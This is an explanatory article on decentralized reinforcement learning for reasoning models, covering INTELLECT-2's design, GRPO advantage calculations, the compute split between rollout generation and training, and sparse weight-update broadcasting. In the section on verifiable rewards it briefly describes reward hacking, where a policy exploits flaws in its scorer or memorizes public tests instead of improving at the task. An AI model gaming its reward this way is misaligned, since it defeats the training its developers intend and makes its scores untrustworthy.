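# Decentralized reinforcement learning and rollout generation on untrusted nodes

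## How reinforcement learning trains a reasoning model

Decentralized reinforcement learning improves an AI language model using computers in many places, which may belong to people the organizer has never met. It is mostly used for reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. The main example is INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters that the startup Prime Intellect announced in May 2025 in *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025). Outside contributors' machines generated the model's practice attempts, and a central cluster that the company trusted used them to train the model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) still ranked it as the largest run of its kind in December 2025.

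Decentralized training matters to governments as well as engineers. When Prime Intellect launched the run, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) pointed out that much AI policy assumes a handful of companies with enormous clusters will train the powerful systems. That assumption weakens if loose federations can get comparable results by pooling their machines.

### Pretraining, and what comes after it

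A language model is a fixed procedure plus a very large set of numbers, its weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Pretraining gives the weights their first useful values, using a vast quantity of text, mostly from the web. The chips process this text in batches. For each batch, they adjust the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable, then share the change with one another before starting the next batch. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, they do this several times a second, which is why developers have traditionally kept the whole job inside one data center.

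After pretraining, a model usually goes through a middle stage of training on high-quality text and worked reasoning, then reinforcement learning, which on balance now takes more computing than pretraining (Lambert, 2026, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*). Pretraining text supplies the right answer at every token. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) explains, however, that a reinforcement learning dataset holds only prompts, so the system has to generate its own training signal.

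### One training step

Each training step starts with a batch of prompts, such as competition math problems. The model being trained, called the policy, makes several attempts at each prompt. A complete attempt, including its reasoning and any tool use, is a rollout, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group. Rollouts in a group differ because the policy draws each token at random according to its probabilities. A program scores every rollout, and the trainer, meaning the machines that compute and apply changes to the model's weights, uses the scores to update the policy. The new weights go back to the machines that generate rollouts, and the next step starts.

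For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek ran this loop on a pretrained model without tuning it first. Each step used 32 questions, with 16 rollouts per question. Over 10,400 steps, the model's average accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Older methods scored answers with a reward model instead of a program. A reward model is a second neural network, trained to predict which answers people would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for replacing that network with a function that checks the result. For a math problem, the program compares the final answer with the known one. For a coding problem, it runs the submitted code against test cases. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because a policy under heavy training learns to exploit the scorer's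 weaknesses without getting better at the task, a failure known as reward hacking. It still needed reward models for general helpfulness, which no program can check. The method is therefore best suited to math and code, the two subjects INTELLECT-2 used, with 259,000 math problems and 26,000 Python challenges. A deterministic check is also useful when strangers do the work, because anyone with the answer key can rerun it.

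A model can also exploit flaws in a program that checks its answers. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for anything else. The Prime Intellect team gave no partial credit for code that passed only some of its tests, because partial credit might teach the model to memorize the public tests. They then subtracted a penalty for missing a target length set in the prompt.

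### Turning scores into a push on the weights

A correct answer should be reinforced strongly when the policy nearly always fails the problem, but it adds no information when the policy always solves it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, accounts for this by comparing each rollout's score with those of other rollouts for the same prompt. Its predecessor, PPO, trained a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the memory that network would need. Chen and colleagues call GRPO the open-source standard.

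The comparison yields a number for each rollout, its advantage. If the rewards in a group have mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, a rollout with reward *r* has the advantage

$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If one of four rollouts is correct and the other three are wrong, with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the mean reward is 0.25. The correct rollout is 0.75 above the mean, and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. The standard deviation is the square root of (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4, or about 0.433. Dividing each rollout's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives the correct rollout an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The four advantages sum to zero because they are measured from the group's mean.

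The trainer then makes the tokens of the first rollout more probable and the tokens of the other three less so, in proportion to those numbers. Every token in a rollout carries the same advantage. A sound line of reasoning inside a failed attempt goes down with the rest, and the update strengthens whatever else a successful attempt happens to contain. (GRPO also discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference copy, and it caps the incentive to change any token's probability in one update, which matters most when the rollouts are old.)

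Now suppose all four rollouts fail, or all four succeed. Every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and the group provides no training signal. This is common. If the policy solves a problem one time in twenty, a group of 16 rollouts has about a 44% chance of containing no successes, while a group of 64 has about a 4% chance. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, and Chen and colleagues mention the same size for the hard task of writing low-level GPU code, compared with the usual 8 or 16. Easy problems also produce groups with no signal. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, every rollout in the group succeeded on 55% of the problems. The INTELLECT-2 team discarded groups with no signal and requested more rollouts until they had a full batch of useful ones.

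*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies dividing by the standard deviation as a source of bias, because it weights questions differently according to their difficulty. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, goes further and says the formula gives the strongest signal on prompts where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. With right-or-wrong rewards, that is true of a single answer that differs from the rest, but not of the group as a whole. In a group of eight with seven correct answers, the one failure gets an advantage of −2.65, compared with −1 for each failure in an evenly split group. But the seven successes get only 0.38 each, so the absolute values of all eight advantages add up to about 5.3, compared with 8 for the even split. Without the division, the totals would be 1.75 and 4. The division therefore narrows the relative gap between lopsided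 and evenly split groups but doesn't reverse it.

The problem is worse when rewards include small extras for style or length. Four correct rollouts with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.99 produce advantages of 0.58 three times and −1.73 once, so training discourages a trivial flaw as strongly as it would a wrong answer among three right ones. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) drops the division by the standard deviation for this reason.

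### Which machine does what

Rollout generation can be decentralized because the machine that writes a rollout doesn't have to be the one that learns from it. A rollout worker runs the policy and produces rollouts, but doesn't update the shared weights. The trainer updates them, and it usually stays in one place on fast connections. *AuroraRL* (2026) describes such an arrangement across several cloud regions. A central ledger distributes prompts, and workers in each region write rollouts and send them back. One worker per region also passes the weight updates on to its neighbors.

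When the workers belong to strangers, the system adds a third role, the validator, which checks submitted rollouts, mainly to confirm that the worker ran the policy it was supposed to run. INTELLECT-2 had all three roles, and so does grail, a platform that appears in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) and calls its workers "miners". According to the launch post, Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2*, the workers in INTELLECT-2 also ran the scoring program and reported the rewards, so contributors scored their own rollouts before any check by a validator.

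### Four meanings of "decentralized"

People use "decentralized" to mean several different things, and they often treat evidence for one as evidence for another. A training run is distributed if it uses many machines, as every run for a frontier model now does. It is geographically distributed if those machines are at many sites, and permissionless if anyone may join without the organizer's approval. Its machines are untrusted if the organizer doesn't control their owners, who may cheat.

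Cursor trained its model Composer 2 on GPUs in three regions, while its partner Fireworks AI generated the rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe. Each cluster fetched new weights from shared cloud storage and needed no direct link to the trainer. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can use clusters on different continents. Because Cursor chose its partner, the example doesn't show whether the training would work with rollouts from untrusted nodes.

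*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports pretraining a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet links, with open admission and a scoring system to catch bad contributions. The paper contrasts this with INTELLECT-1, an earlier Prime Intellect run that spread pretraining around the world but admitted only approved participants. Despite open admission, the Covenant-72B team expected each participant to supply at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 data-center chips.

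| Run | Stage | Many sites? | Anyone may join? | Untrusted machines? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | Reinforcement learning | Yes | No | No |
| INTELLECT-1 | Pretraining | Yes | No | Outsiders, but approved ones |
| Covenant-72B | Pretraining | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| INTELLECT-2 | Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Yes, for rollouts only |

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) argues, with some justification, that policy debate confuses two kinds of training. It uses "distributed" for training across many sites under one coordinator, as with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and "decentralised" for training on community machines with no central coordinator. INTELLECT-2 fits neither definition because it used community machines under central coordination. Epoch AI counted more than 800 community rollout workers, which together generated 16 answers to each of 256 prompts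 per step. Prime Intellect let only trusted parties run the trainer, the validators and the servers that distributed weights, and its central software invited each new machine and removed any that failed a check. The company later trained a larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting.

### The argument in six premises

According to the launch post, training reasoning models is even better suited to decentralization than pretraining is. Jaghouar and colleagues explain why in more detail. They built the system, so their account is the best informed, but they also have an interest in the claim. Covenant-72B has already shown that strangers can pretrain a model together, so the question is whether reinforcement learning makes decentralized training substantially easier.

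The case depends on six premises. The fourth and fifth apply only when rollouts run on other people's machines, so a company that spreads rollouts over its own sites doesn't need them.

1. **Rollouts are most of the work.** If writing attempts took a small share of the computing, handing it to outsiders would save little, and the central trainer would remain nearly as large as before.

2. **Little must cross the network.** Rollouts are text and travel easily. The updated weights, which go the other way, are far bulkier, and every worker needs them.

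3. **Late rollouts still teach.** While a distant worker downloads weights and writes its attempts, the trainer moves on. Those attempts then come from an older policy than the one they train.

4. **The organizer can check strangers' work cheaply.** A check that costs as much as writing the rollout would wipe out the benefit of having help. The check also has to catch the kinds of cheating that pay.

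5. **Strangers' hardware can run the model.** A rollout worker avoids the memory cost of training, but it still has to run the policy, alone or jointly with other machines, and fast enough for its rollouts to be of use.

6. **The gains are worth having.** A run could satisfy the other five premises and still end with a model scarcely better than the one its organizers downloaded at the start.

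## How much of the computing goes into rollouts

Jaghouar and colleagues reported that INTELLECT-2 used about 4.5 times as much computing for generating rollouts as for training. At that ratio, outsiders could do more than four-fifths of the computing, and the organizer would need only a fairly small cluster of its own. The usual estimate suggests that training would take more computing than rollouts, because training on a token takes about three times as much computing as generating it.

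The answer depends partly on which of three things "computing" means. Floating-point operations (FLOP) measure the arithmetic a run performs. GPU-hours measure how long the run occupies the chips, including time when they do very little. Elapsed time is how long the run takes by the clock, which depends on how many machines work in parallel. An organizer mostly pays for GPU-hours, while legal thresholds for training compute are set in FLOP.

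### What a token costs

To generate one token, a model with *N* parameters does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2*N* floating-point operations (FLOP). To train on a token, the trainer repeats that calculation and then works backward through the model to find how each parameter should change. The backward pass takes about 4*N* FLOP, for a total of 6*N*. For a 32-billion-parameter model like INTELLECT-2, that is 64 billion FLOP to generate a token and 192 billion to train on it. If a model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, *N* counts only the parameters in use. The estimate leaves out the computation for attention to earlier tokens, which grows with the length of the rollout.

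So if the trainer uses every rollout once, generation takes a quarter of the FLOP and training takes three quarters. In practice the trainer often does more than 6*N* per token. INTELLECT-2's trainer spent another 2*N* recalculating the probability of every token, because the workers' software didn't report those probabilities accurately enough. The trainer also saved memory by throwing away intermediate results and computing them again, which typically adds about 2*N*. That brings training to about 10*N* per token and reduces generation's share to about a sixth.

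Suppose the workers write *w* tokens for every one that reaches the trainer, and the trainer goes over each of those *k* times. Then

$$\frac{\text{generation FLOP}}{\text{training FLOP}} \approx \frac{2N \times w}{6N \times k} = \frac{w}{3k}$$

Generation takes more FLOP than training only when *w* is more than three times *k*. The length of a rollout doesn't affect this comparison, because a rollout that is twice as long also gives the trainer twice as many tokens to process. Jaghouar and colleagues expect inference to take a growing share, both because models will reason for longer and because harder tasks produce fewer useful rollouts. The second reason is more convincing.

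### Why workers write more than the trainer uses

Many systems discard groups with no training signal, and the cost of doing so depends on how often the policy solves the problem. If its chance of success is *p* and each group has *G* rollouts of similar length, then

$$w = \frac{1}{1 - p^G - (1-p)^G}$$

With groups of 16, a problem that the policy solves one time in 20 requires writing about 1.8 tokens for each token kept (*w* ≈ 1.8). At one success in 40, *w* reaches 3 and generation takes as many FLOP as training. At one in 200, *w* is about 13. The same figures apply to problems that the policy fails, rather than solves, at these rates.

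Developers can avoid some of this waste by choosing problems of the right difficulty before training starts. When Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on an unfiltered set of math problems, its rewards barely improved. After they kept only the problems that the model had solved one to four times in eight attempts, its rewards rose substantially. Generating those eight attempts also takes inference, but it only has to be done once.

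Other rollouts are wasted because they arrive late or fail a validator's checks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), when the American AI company Reflection trained its open-weight model Beam with reinforcement learning, its system discarded rollouts that missed their deadlines and kept a group only if enough of its rollouts had finished.

### Slow decoding and GPU-hours

A rollout worker writes a rollout one token at a time (decoding), and for each token the chip must read the model's weights from memory. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take up about 64 gigabytes. NVIDIA's H100 chip reads about 3,350 gigabytes a second, so a worker writing a single rollout on one H100 produces at most about 52 tokens a second and uses about 0.3% of the chip's capacity for arithmetic.

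Generating many rollouts at once is more efficient because they share each pass through the weights. But each rollout also needs its own stored record of the tokens so far, and long rollouts soon fill the memory left over after the weights. In training, the full text already exists, so the trainer can process thousands of tokens in parallel in each pass. Generation can therefore take fewer FLOP than training and still occupy far more GPU-hours.

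For Beam, Reflection had configured 8,576 GPUs at peak for generating rollouts and 1,920 for training, a ratio of about 4.5 to 1. If the trainer had used every token exactly once, the rollout GPUs would have done a third as much arithmetic in total as the training GPUs, or about a thirteenth as much per GPU.

The real gap was probably smaller, because the rollout GPUs also generated rollouts that the system later discarded and reprocessed a lot of text. When new weights arrived during a rollout with several rounds of tool use, the worker recalculated the whole context under those weights at the start of the next round. The simple figure of 2*N* per generated token leaves out this recalculation.

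GPU-hours omit most of the computing for tool use, which happens in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that mostly run on ordinary processors. Reflection ran about 1.3 billion sandboxes, counting evaluations and experiments, and its fleet peaked at 883,006 virtual CPUs, according to Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*. A decentralized version of such a run would also need somewhere to run its sandboxes.

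### How solid is the INTELLECT-2 ratio?

Jaghouar and colleagues give the FLOP ratio as 4.5 in their results and roughly 4 in their discussion, but don't explain how they counted FLOP. The trainer divided each step's 4,096 training rollouts into eight batches of 512, so it used each rollout once. With *k* equal to 1, a ratio of 4.5 requires 13.5 tokens written for every token trained on. If the rollouts were of similar length, the workers would have written about 55,000 per step for the trainer to use 4,096. Counting the trainer's extra passes brings training to 10*N* per token and raises the requirement to 22.5 tokens.

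Discarded groups could account for this only if they made up about 93% of the total. That is possible, because the team had chosen its problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, and many of them may have been too easy for the much stronger 32-billion-parameter model it was training. But the length penalty would usually give two correct rollouts of different lengths different total rewards, so the filter could have discarded this many groups only if it ignored that penalty.

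The team may instead have multiplied the time each GPU spent on the job by the GPU's maximum speed. The result would then measure GPU-hours, adjusted for chip speed, and would include arithmetic that the rollout workers could have done but didn't. This is only a guess, but it would make the number unremarkable, since the ratio of GPUs in Beam is also 4.5 to 1. If the INTELLECT-2 ratio is meant to compare the arithmetic actually done, it needs an explanation that Jaghouar and colleagues don't provide.

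In the run with shorter target lengths, the workers had a full batch of verified rollouts about 22 minutes after the new weights reached them, and the trainer also took about 22 minutes per step. In the run with longer targets, the figures were 29 and 21 minutes. These times indicate how well the organizers matched the workers and the trainer so that neither waited long for the other. They don't measure how much of the computing went into rollouts, because doubling the number of workers would roughly halve the time needed to fill a batch without changing the total work.

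### Evidence from other runs

Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes an early version of the grail platform, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with rollouts from paid outside workers. In each six-minute round, the workers produced three to four times as many rollouts as the trainer could use. By the formula above, generation took between 1 and 1.3 times as many FLOP as training, compared with 4.5 times for INTELLECT-2.

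Some of that surplus was useful because it let the trainer discard groups with no signal, rank the rest partly by reward per token, and keep only the best. But some of it may reflect how the network paid workers. A worker's score rose with the fourth power of its share of the rollouts, so a worker with twice the output of another got 16 times the score. One GPU running the default software produced about 128 rollouts per round, while the most productive worker submitted more than 7,000. The trainer also sat idle while data moved, which reduced the number of rollouts it could use.

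A high ratio of generation to training isn't necessarily good for decentralization. It can mean that outsiders are taking over work the organizer would otherwise have to do, or that they are doing work nobody needs. Jaghouar and colleagues call it convenient that discarding groups creates more work for decentralized workers, but somebody still pays for the discarded rollouts. Templar Research cites INTELLECT-2's ratio as a reason to decentralize generation, so Templar's choice of design isn't independent support for that ratio.

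In some runs, training uses more of the hardware than rollouts do. *Maco-RL* (2026), which trains agents on a mix of tasks, used 64 accelerators for training and 32 for inference in its first stage, later raised to 40. This is partly because training needs more memory. The trainer has to store gradients and other data alongside the weights, and in this run it spread a single copy of the model over all 64 devices, while a copy that only generated text fit on four.

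The bottleneck can also move as engineers improve the software. *CaPtain* (2026), a project to train agents that control robots, used one eight-GPU machine for rollouts and another for training. Faster inference and simulation helped cut a training round from 1,812 to 1,246 seconds, after which training was slower than rollout generation. Some systems have no fixed split. Every GPU in *Avalon-M1* (2026) switches between inference and training, so measuring the split would require a record of the time spent on each.

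| Case | Measure | Rollouts : training | Trainer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rollout used once | FLOP, at 2*N* and 6*N* | 0.33 : 1 | 75% |
| grail-v0 | FLOP, estimated from rollout counts | 1–1.3 : 1 | 43–50% |
| INTELLECT-2 | FLOP, method unexplained | 4.5 : 1 | 18% |
| Beam | GPUs, at peak | 4.5 : 1 | 18% |
| *Maco-RL*, first stage | Accelerators | 0.5–0.6 : 1 | 62–67% |

If outsiders generated every rollout, the organizer would still have to supply the trainer's share of the computing. The first premise looks strong for a run like Beam and weak for one like *Maco-RL*. Beam is the better guide to large runs on long agent tasks, but it is only one run, and a peak allocation of GPUs doesn't measure how much computing the trainer and the rollouts each used.

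### Reinforcement learning's share of frontier compute

The share of a model's total training computing that could move to outside workers also depends on how much reinforcement learning uses compared with pretraining. Lambert compared the two in GPU-hours for three models.

| Model | Pretraining GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning GPU-hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | About 5% |
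| Beam, October 2026 | Under 4.1 million | About 7.1 million | Over 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | About 0.11 million (estimated) | About 0.44 million | About 4 times |

The change since DeepSeek R1 is large, though three models don't establish a smooth trend. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, has the highest ratio, but also the least certain one. The company disclosed how long pretraining took but not how many GPUs it used, so Lambert had to estimate the GPU-hours. The ratio is also high largely because pretraining used little compute, since the model's reinforcement learning took only about a sixteenth as many GPU-hours as Beam's.

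These totals include both the trainer and the rollout workers. If Beam's peak split of GPUs between the two held for the full four weeks, rollout generation took roughly 5.8 million GPU-hours, more than all of pretraining.

Lambert cautions that reinforcement learning's share of FLOP is smaller than its share of GPU-hours, because sampling takes so much of the time. Beam's figures suggest that the difference is large. Reflection pretrained the model on 23.8 trillion tokens, at about 6*N* FLOP each. A token that the policy writes and the trainer uses once takes about 8*N* FLOP. With 100 million rollouts, reinforcement learning would match pretraining in FLOP only if the average rollout contained about 180,000 tokens. (Reflection's count of more than 100 million includes trial runs and a later distillation stage. Its production jobs account for more than 80 million, and at 80 million the average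 would have to be over 220,000.) Half of the rollouts finished within about 12 minutes, which makes such averages unlikely. Rereading context would add compute and lower the required average somewhat, but Beam's reinforcement learning probably took fewer FLOP than its pretraining despite using over 1.7 times the GPU-hours.

Information about the biggest American labs is less direct. Lambert reproduces a chart from the research firm SemiAnalysis that estimates how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their computing. Pretraining falls from 67% in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the last quarter of 2026, while post-training, including reinforcement learning, rises from 5% to 55%. The figures for later quarters are estimates, and post-training covers more than rollouts. Even so, a shift that large would mean far more work in the stage best suited to decentralization.

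### What could shrink the rollout share

Faster decoding is the most obvious way to reduce the GPU-hours spent on rollouts. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one parallel pass, so each reading of the weights produces more output. Reflection built a 1.93-billion-parameter drafting model to serve Beam to users. The same technique could speed up rollouts, although the drafting model would need to keep up as the policy changed. Smaller software changes also help. In *CaPtain*, a faster attention routine and a change to how the server scheduled prompt reading raised output per GPU by 17.6%. These methods do little to reduce FLOP, and speculative decoding can even increase it, because the large model also processes drafted tokens that it rejects.

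Reusing rollouts would cut generation's share by both measures. If the trainer goes over each rollout twice and discards none, training takes 12*N* FLOP per token, and generation falls from a quarter of the total FLOP to a seventh. Reuse is limited because the policy changes with each update, which makes a reused rollout less representative of the model being trained. Predicting better which problems will produce a useful group would also lower the share, because workers would generate fewer rollouts that the trainer discards.

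Jaghouar and colleagues would prefer rollouts to take a larger share of the computing. They suggest methods such as VinePPO, which generates extra continuations from partway through a solution to estimate how promising that point is. Whether the extra generation is worthwhile depends on how much it improves learning and how much outside inference costs. A method that triples generation for a slight improvement would not be a sensible way to train, even though it would suit a decentralized network.

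Distillation, in which a student model learns from one or more teachers, has a more complicated effect. The version that needs the least computing trains the student on text the teachers have already generated, which developers can reuse for many students. Reflection tried this to combine two specialized versions of Beam, but it didn't recover the full performance of both. The company then added on-policy distillation, in which the student generates its own rollouts and the teachers supply a target probability for every possible next token.

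That method still needs many rollouts, with each step using 4,096, eight for each of 512 tasks. But the student learns wherever its predictions differ from the teacher's, even if all eight attempts fail, so there is no need to discard groups with identical rewards. Generating a token takes 2*N* FLOP, running a teacher of the same size on it takes another 2*N*, and training on it takes 6*N*, so generation accounts for about a fifth of the total. Lambert lists DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra among the other models that use this approach. Large-scale rollouts are still needed, however, because Reflection had first trained both of Beam's teachers with reinforcement learning.

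## What has to cross the network

Ordinary pretraining needs a lot of communication because every worker is also a trainer, and the workers have to share their changes before each new batch. In the standard arrangement, called data parallelism, each worker holds a copy of the model and shares a gradient, which contains one number for every weight and indicates how that weight should change. For a model with 32 billion parameters, a gradient in the 32-bit format FP32 takes up 128 GB, and each worker has to send and receive at least that much at every update. (A 16-bit gradient takes half as much.)

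Rollout workers don't need to exchange anything with one another. The prompts they receive and the rollouts they return are small, so the amount of data that must cross the network depends mainly on the weights they download.

### One step of INTELLECT-2

INTELLECT-2's trainer used 4,096 rollouts per step. Jaghouar and colleagues don't give an average length, but target lengths in the main run ranged from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, so 8,000 is a reasonable guess. A token stored as an integer takes 4 bytes, and the proof that lets a validator check which model wrote it adds roughly 8 more. At 12 bytes per token, the rollouts from all the workers come to about 0.4 GB per step. If the workers wrote 13.5 times as many rollouts as the trainer used, as the reported FLOP ratio would imply, the total would be only about 5.3 GB.

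Prompts added almost nothing to network traffic because each worker picked its own problems from the dataset, using a seed calculated from its address, the step number and the number of files it had already submitted. But every worker had to download 62 GB of new weights.

| What moves | Route | Amount per step |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Trainer to workers | Close to zero |
| Rollouts and proofs | All workers to trainer | About 0.4 GB in total |
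| Updated weights | Trainer to each worker | 62 GB |
| Gradients, if the workers trained instead | Each worker to the others | 128 GB at each of 8 updates |

The last row overstates reinforcement learning's advantage, because pretraining over the internet no longer has to exchange gradients at every update. In a method called DiLoCo, each worker trains alone for many updates and then shares its accumulated change. Jaghouar and colleagues say that such techniques can cut communication by up to a factor of 100, which would reduce the 128 GB to about 1.3 GB per update. INTELLECT-2 sent each worker 62 GB for every eight updates, or nearly 8 GB per update, so it had no advantage in bytes over efficient decentralized pretraining.

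A rollout worker can keep generating rollouts with its old weights while the new ones download. If it disconnects, the trainer loses only that worker's rollouts. In data-parallel training, by contrast, one slow worker can hold up all the others.

### SHARDCAST

If the trainer sent 62 GB directly to each of a hundred workers, it would have to upload 6.2 terabytes per step. Prime Intellect instead built SHARDCAST, a network of relay servers similar to the content delivery networks used for online video. The trainer cuts each new set of weights into pieces and streams them to the relays, and workers start downloading the first pieces before the last ones have arrived.

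Each worker first requests a test file from every relay to estimate each relay's speed and reliability. It then chooses relays at random, favoring those with the highest expected throughput. This works better than always using the fastest relay, partly because the workers don't all crowd onto one server and partly because several connections together carry more data than one. After assembling the weights, the worker computes a checksum and compares it with the trainer's. If they differ, it discards the download and waits for the next version, since a second attempt would probably finish too late to be useful.

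Prime Intellect sent the pieces through relays run by trusted parties instead of having workers pass them to one another. The team rejected direct transfers because they would have exposed contributors to attack by revealing their internet addresses to strangers.

A broadcast to all workers took 14 minutes on average, a rate of about 590 megabits per second (Mb/s). Because this overlapped with training and rollout generation, Jaghouar and colleagues describe the design as having no communication overhead. That fairly describes how busy the trainer's GPUs were, but the overlap works only if the trainer accepts rollouts generated with older weights, so a slow network still causes delay.

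The 62 GB download also excludes people with ordinary connections. At 100 Mb/s it takes about 83 minutes, while the trainer finished a step roughly every 22 minutes. A worker on that connection would have been nearly four steps behind before it generated its first token, and the run was designed for a delay of two steps.

### Why most stored weights stay the same

The broadcast can shrink because a training update leaves most of the weights that workers use exactly as they were. The reason is rounding. BF16 has only 128 possible values between one power of two and the next, so a stored weight *w* moves to a neighboring value only if the change is larger than about half the gap between them:

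$$|\Delta w| \gtrsim \frac{|w|}{256}$$

The threshold is approximate, since the gap is fixed between powers of two and a weight may already be close to a rounding boundary.

The size of the change depends mostly on the learning rate, *η*. Nearly all these systems apply gradients with Adam, which divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. The result is a change of about *η* whether the gradients are large or small, so only weights smaller than about 256*η* are likely to change in a single update.

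With a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, that cutoff is about 0.00077. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* examined five models and found that 95% to 98% of their weights were above it. A typical weight of 0.01 has a threshold of about 0.00004, which would take around 13 updates in the same direction to cross.

The trainer keeps its own copy of the weights in FP32, where these small updates accumulate until the rounded BF16 value changes. The workers run only the BF16 copy, so skipping the unchanged values gives them exactly the same weights as a full download.

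In training runs with models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, about 99% of BF16 weights were identical from one update to the next, and the figure stayed above 98% even in the worst steps. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, independently found at least 98% in models from 8 to 671 billion parameters. They also measured the same kind of update in four number formats, using a 30-billion-parameter model:

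| Format | Weights that changed per update |
|---|---|
| FP32 | 99.46% |
| FP16 | 2.43% |
| BF16 | 0.61% |
| FP8 | 0.07% |

This is strong support for the rounding explanation. Almost every weight changes in FP32, and the coarser the rounding, the fewer changes survive it.

Two other groups report similar BF16 figures. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *NeMo-DCR* that 0.6% to 1.2% of weights changed per step in six models, though they measured only the first five steps. *AuroraRL* reports 0.96% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 2.56% for a Llama 3 model of the same size. The saving therefore varies about fourfold between models, but all four groups found that the great majority of weights stay the same.

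A system has to record changes one weight at a time, because the changes are scattered across the model. Hu and colleagues found that about 95% of the model's weight tables contained at least one changed value at each step, so skipping whole sections of the model wouldn't work.

### Sending only the changes

PULSESync, the method that grail uses to update its workers, does this in five steps:

1. The trainer compares the new BF16 weights with the previous version and lists every position where they differ, along with the new value.
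2. It sorts the positions and replaces each with its distance from the one before. The distances are small numbers, which take fewer bytes to store.
3. It compresses the list with a standard algorithm and attaches a checksum of the complete new weights.
4. The worker decompresses the list, adds up the distances to recover the positions, and overwrites the old values.
5. The worker computes the checksum of its updated weights. If it doesn't match, the worker goes back to the last full copy and rebuilds from there.

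*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* describes a live test on grail with two 7-billion-parameter models, one learning math and the other code. The workers were anonymous outsiders, connected over the public internet at about 400 Mb/s. The average update was 108 MB, about 130 times smaller than the full 14 GB of weights. Every reconstructed copy of the weights passed its checksum. Downloading and applying an update took about 4 seconds, compared with 280 seconds for a full copy.

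The learning rate in that test was 10⁻⁶. At 3 × 10⁻⁶, where more weights change, the same method made the data about 79 times smaller. The transfer would still have been a minor part of grail's six-minute rounds.

Sending 1% of the weights doesn't automatically reduce the traffic to 1%, because the worker also has to know where each value belongs. A BF16 value takes 2 bytes and a plain position takes 4. If a fraction *ρ* of the weights changes, the reduction is

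$$\frac{2}{\rho \times (2+4)} = \frac{1}{3\rho}$$

or about 33 times when *ρ* is 1%. Hu and colleagues estimate that encoding the distances and compressing the values brings the cost down from 6 bytes per change to about 3.2. At the 0.62% rate they measured for one model, that gives a reduction of about 100 times. Further savings may be possible, because by the tenth step more than 70% of the changed positions had already changed in an earlier step.

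INTELLECT-2 didn't use any of this. If 1% of its weights had changed between broadcasts, the update would have been about 1 GB at 3.2 bytes per change. At SHARDCAST's average speed, that would have taken 14 seconds to deliver instead of 14 minutes, and the worker with a 100 Mb/s connection would have needed about 80 seconds. The share of weights that changed might have been below 1%, since INTELLECT-2's learning rate was only 3 × 10⁻⁷, although each broadcast covered eight training updates. With broadcasts of this size, a home connection would be fast enough for downloading weights.

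### AuroraRL on slower links

*AuroraRL* is designed for GPUs rented from several cloud providers, where connections between sites typically run at 1 to 10 gigabits per second (Gb/s). Sending a full 8-billion-parameter model at 1 Gb/s takes 128 seconds, while the workers need only about 45 seconds to generate a batch of rollouts. Even if they generate rollouts during the transfer, the workers spend most of their time waiting.

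AuroraRL reduces each update for this model from 15.6 GB to 202 MB. The trainer sends the first changes while still searching for the rest, and splits them across parallel connections so that a lost packet on one doesn't delay the others. Each update has a version number, and workers switch to the new weights only between batches, once they have the whole update.

On a US-Canada link that varied between 0.5 and 1 Gb/s, sending an update took 4.7 seconds over one connection and 2.9 seconds over several. Finding the changes took about 5 seconds, so the network was no longer the slowest part. Five training steps took just over 5 minutes, compared with almost 16 minutes when the trainer sent full weights.

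The experimenters also varied the link speed artificially. Sending the same model's full weights took 17.3 seconds at 10 Gb/s and 566 seconds at 0.25 Gb/s. AuroraRL needed 0.25 seconds at 10 Gb/s, and by division its 202 MB should take about 6.5 seconds at 0.25 Gb/s. In a separate test with a 4-billion-parameter model, spreading four workers over four regions instead of one reduced output by 13.7% with AuroraRL and by 83% with full weights.

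AuroraRL came within 9% of the estimated speed of a single data center with very fast links. The team calculated that estimate from their own distributed runs, substituting the transfer times of a faster network, rather than testing on a real cluster. It therefore leaves out any other difference that a single site would make. The workers were rented data-center GPUs, so the results are better evidence about cloud regions than about volunteers' machines.

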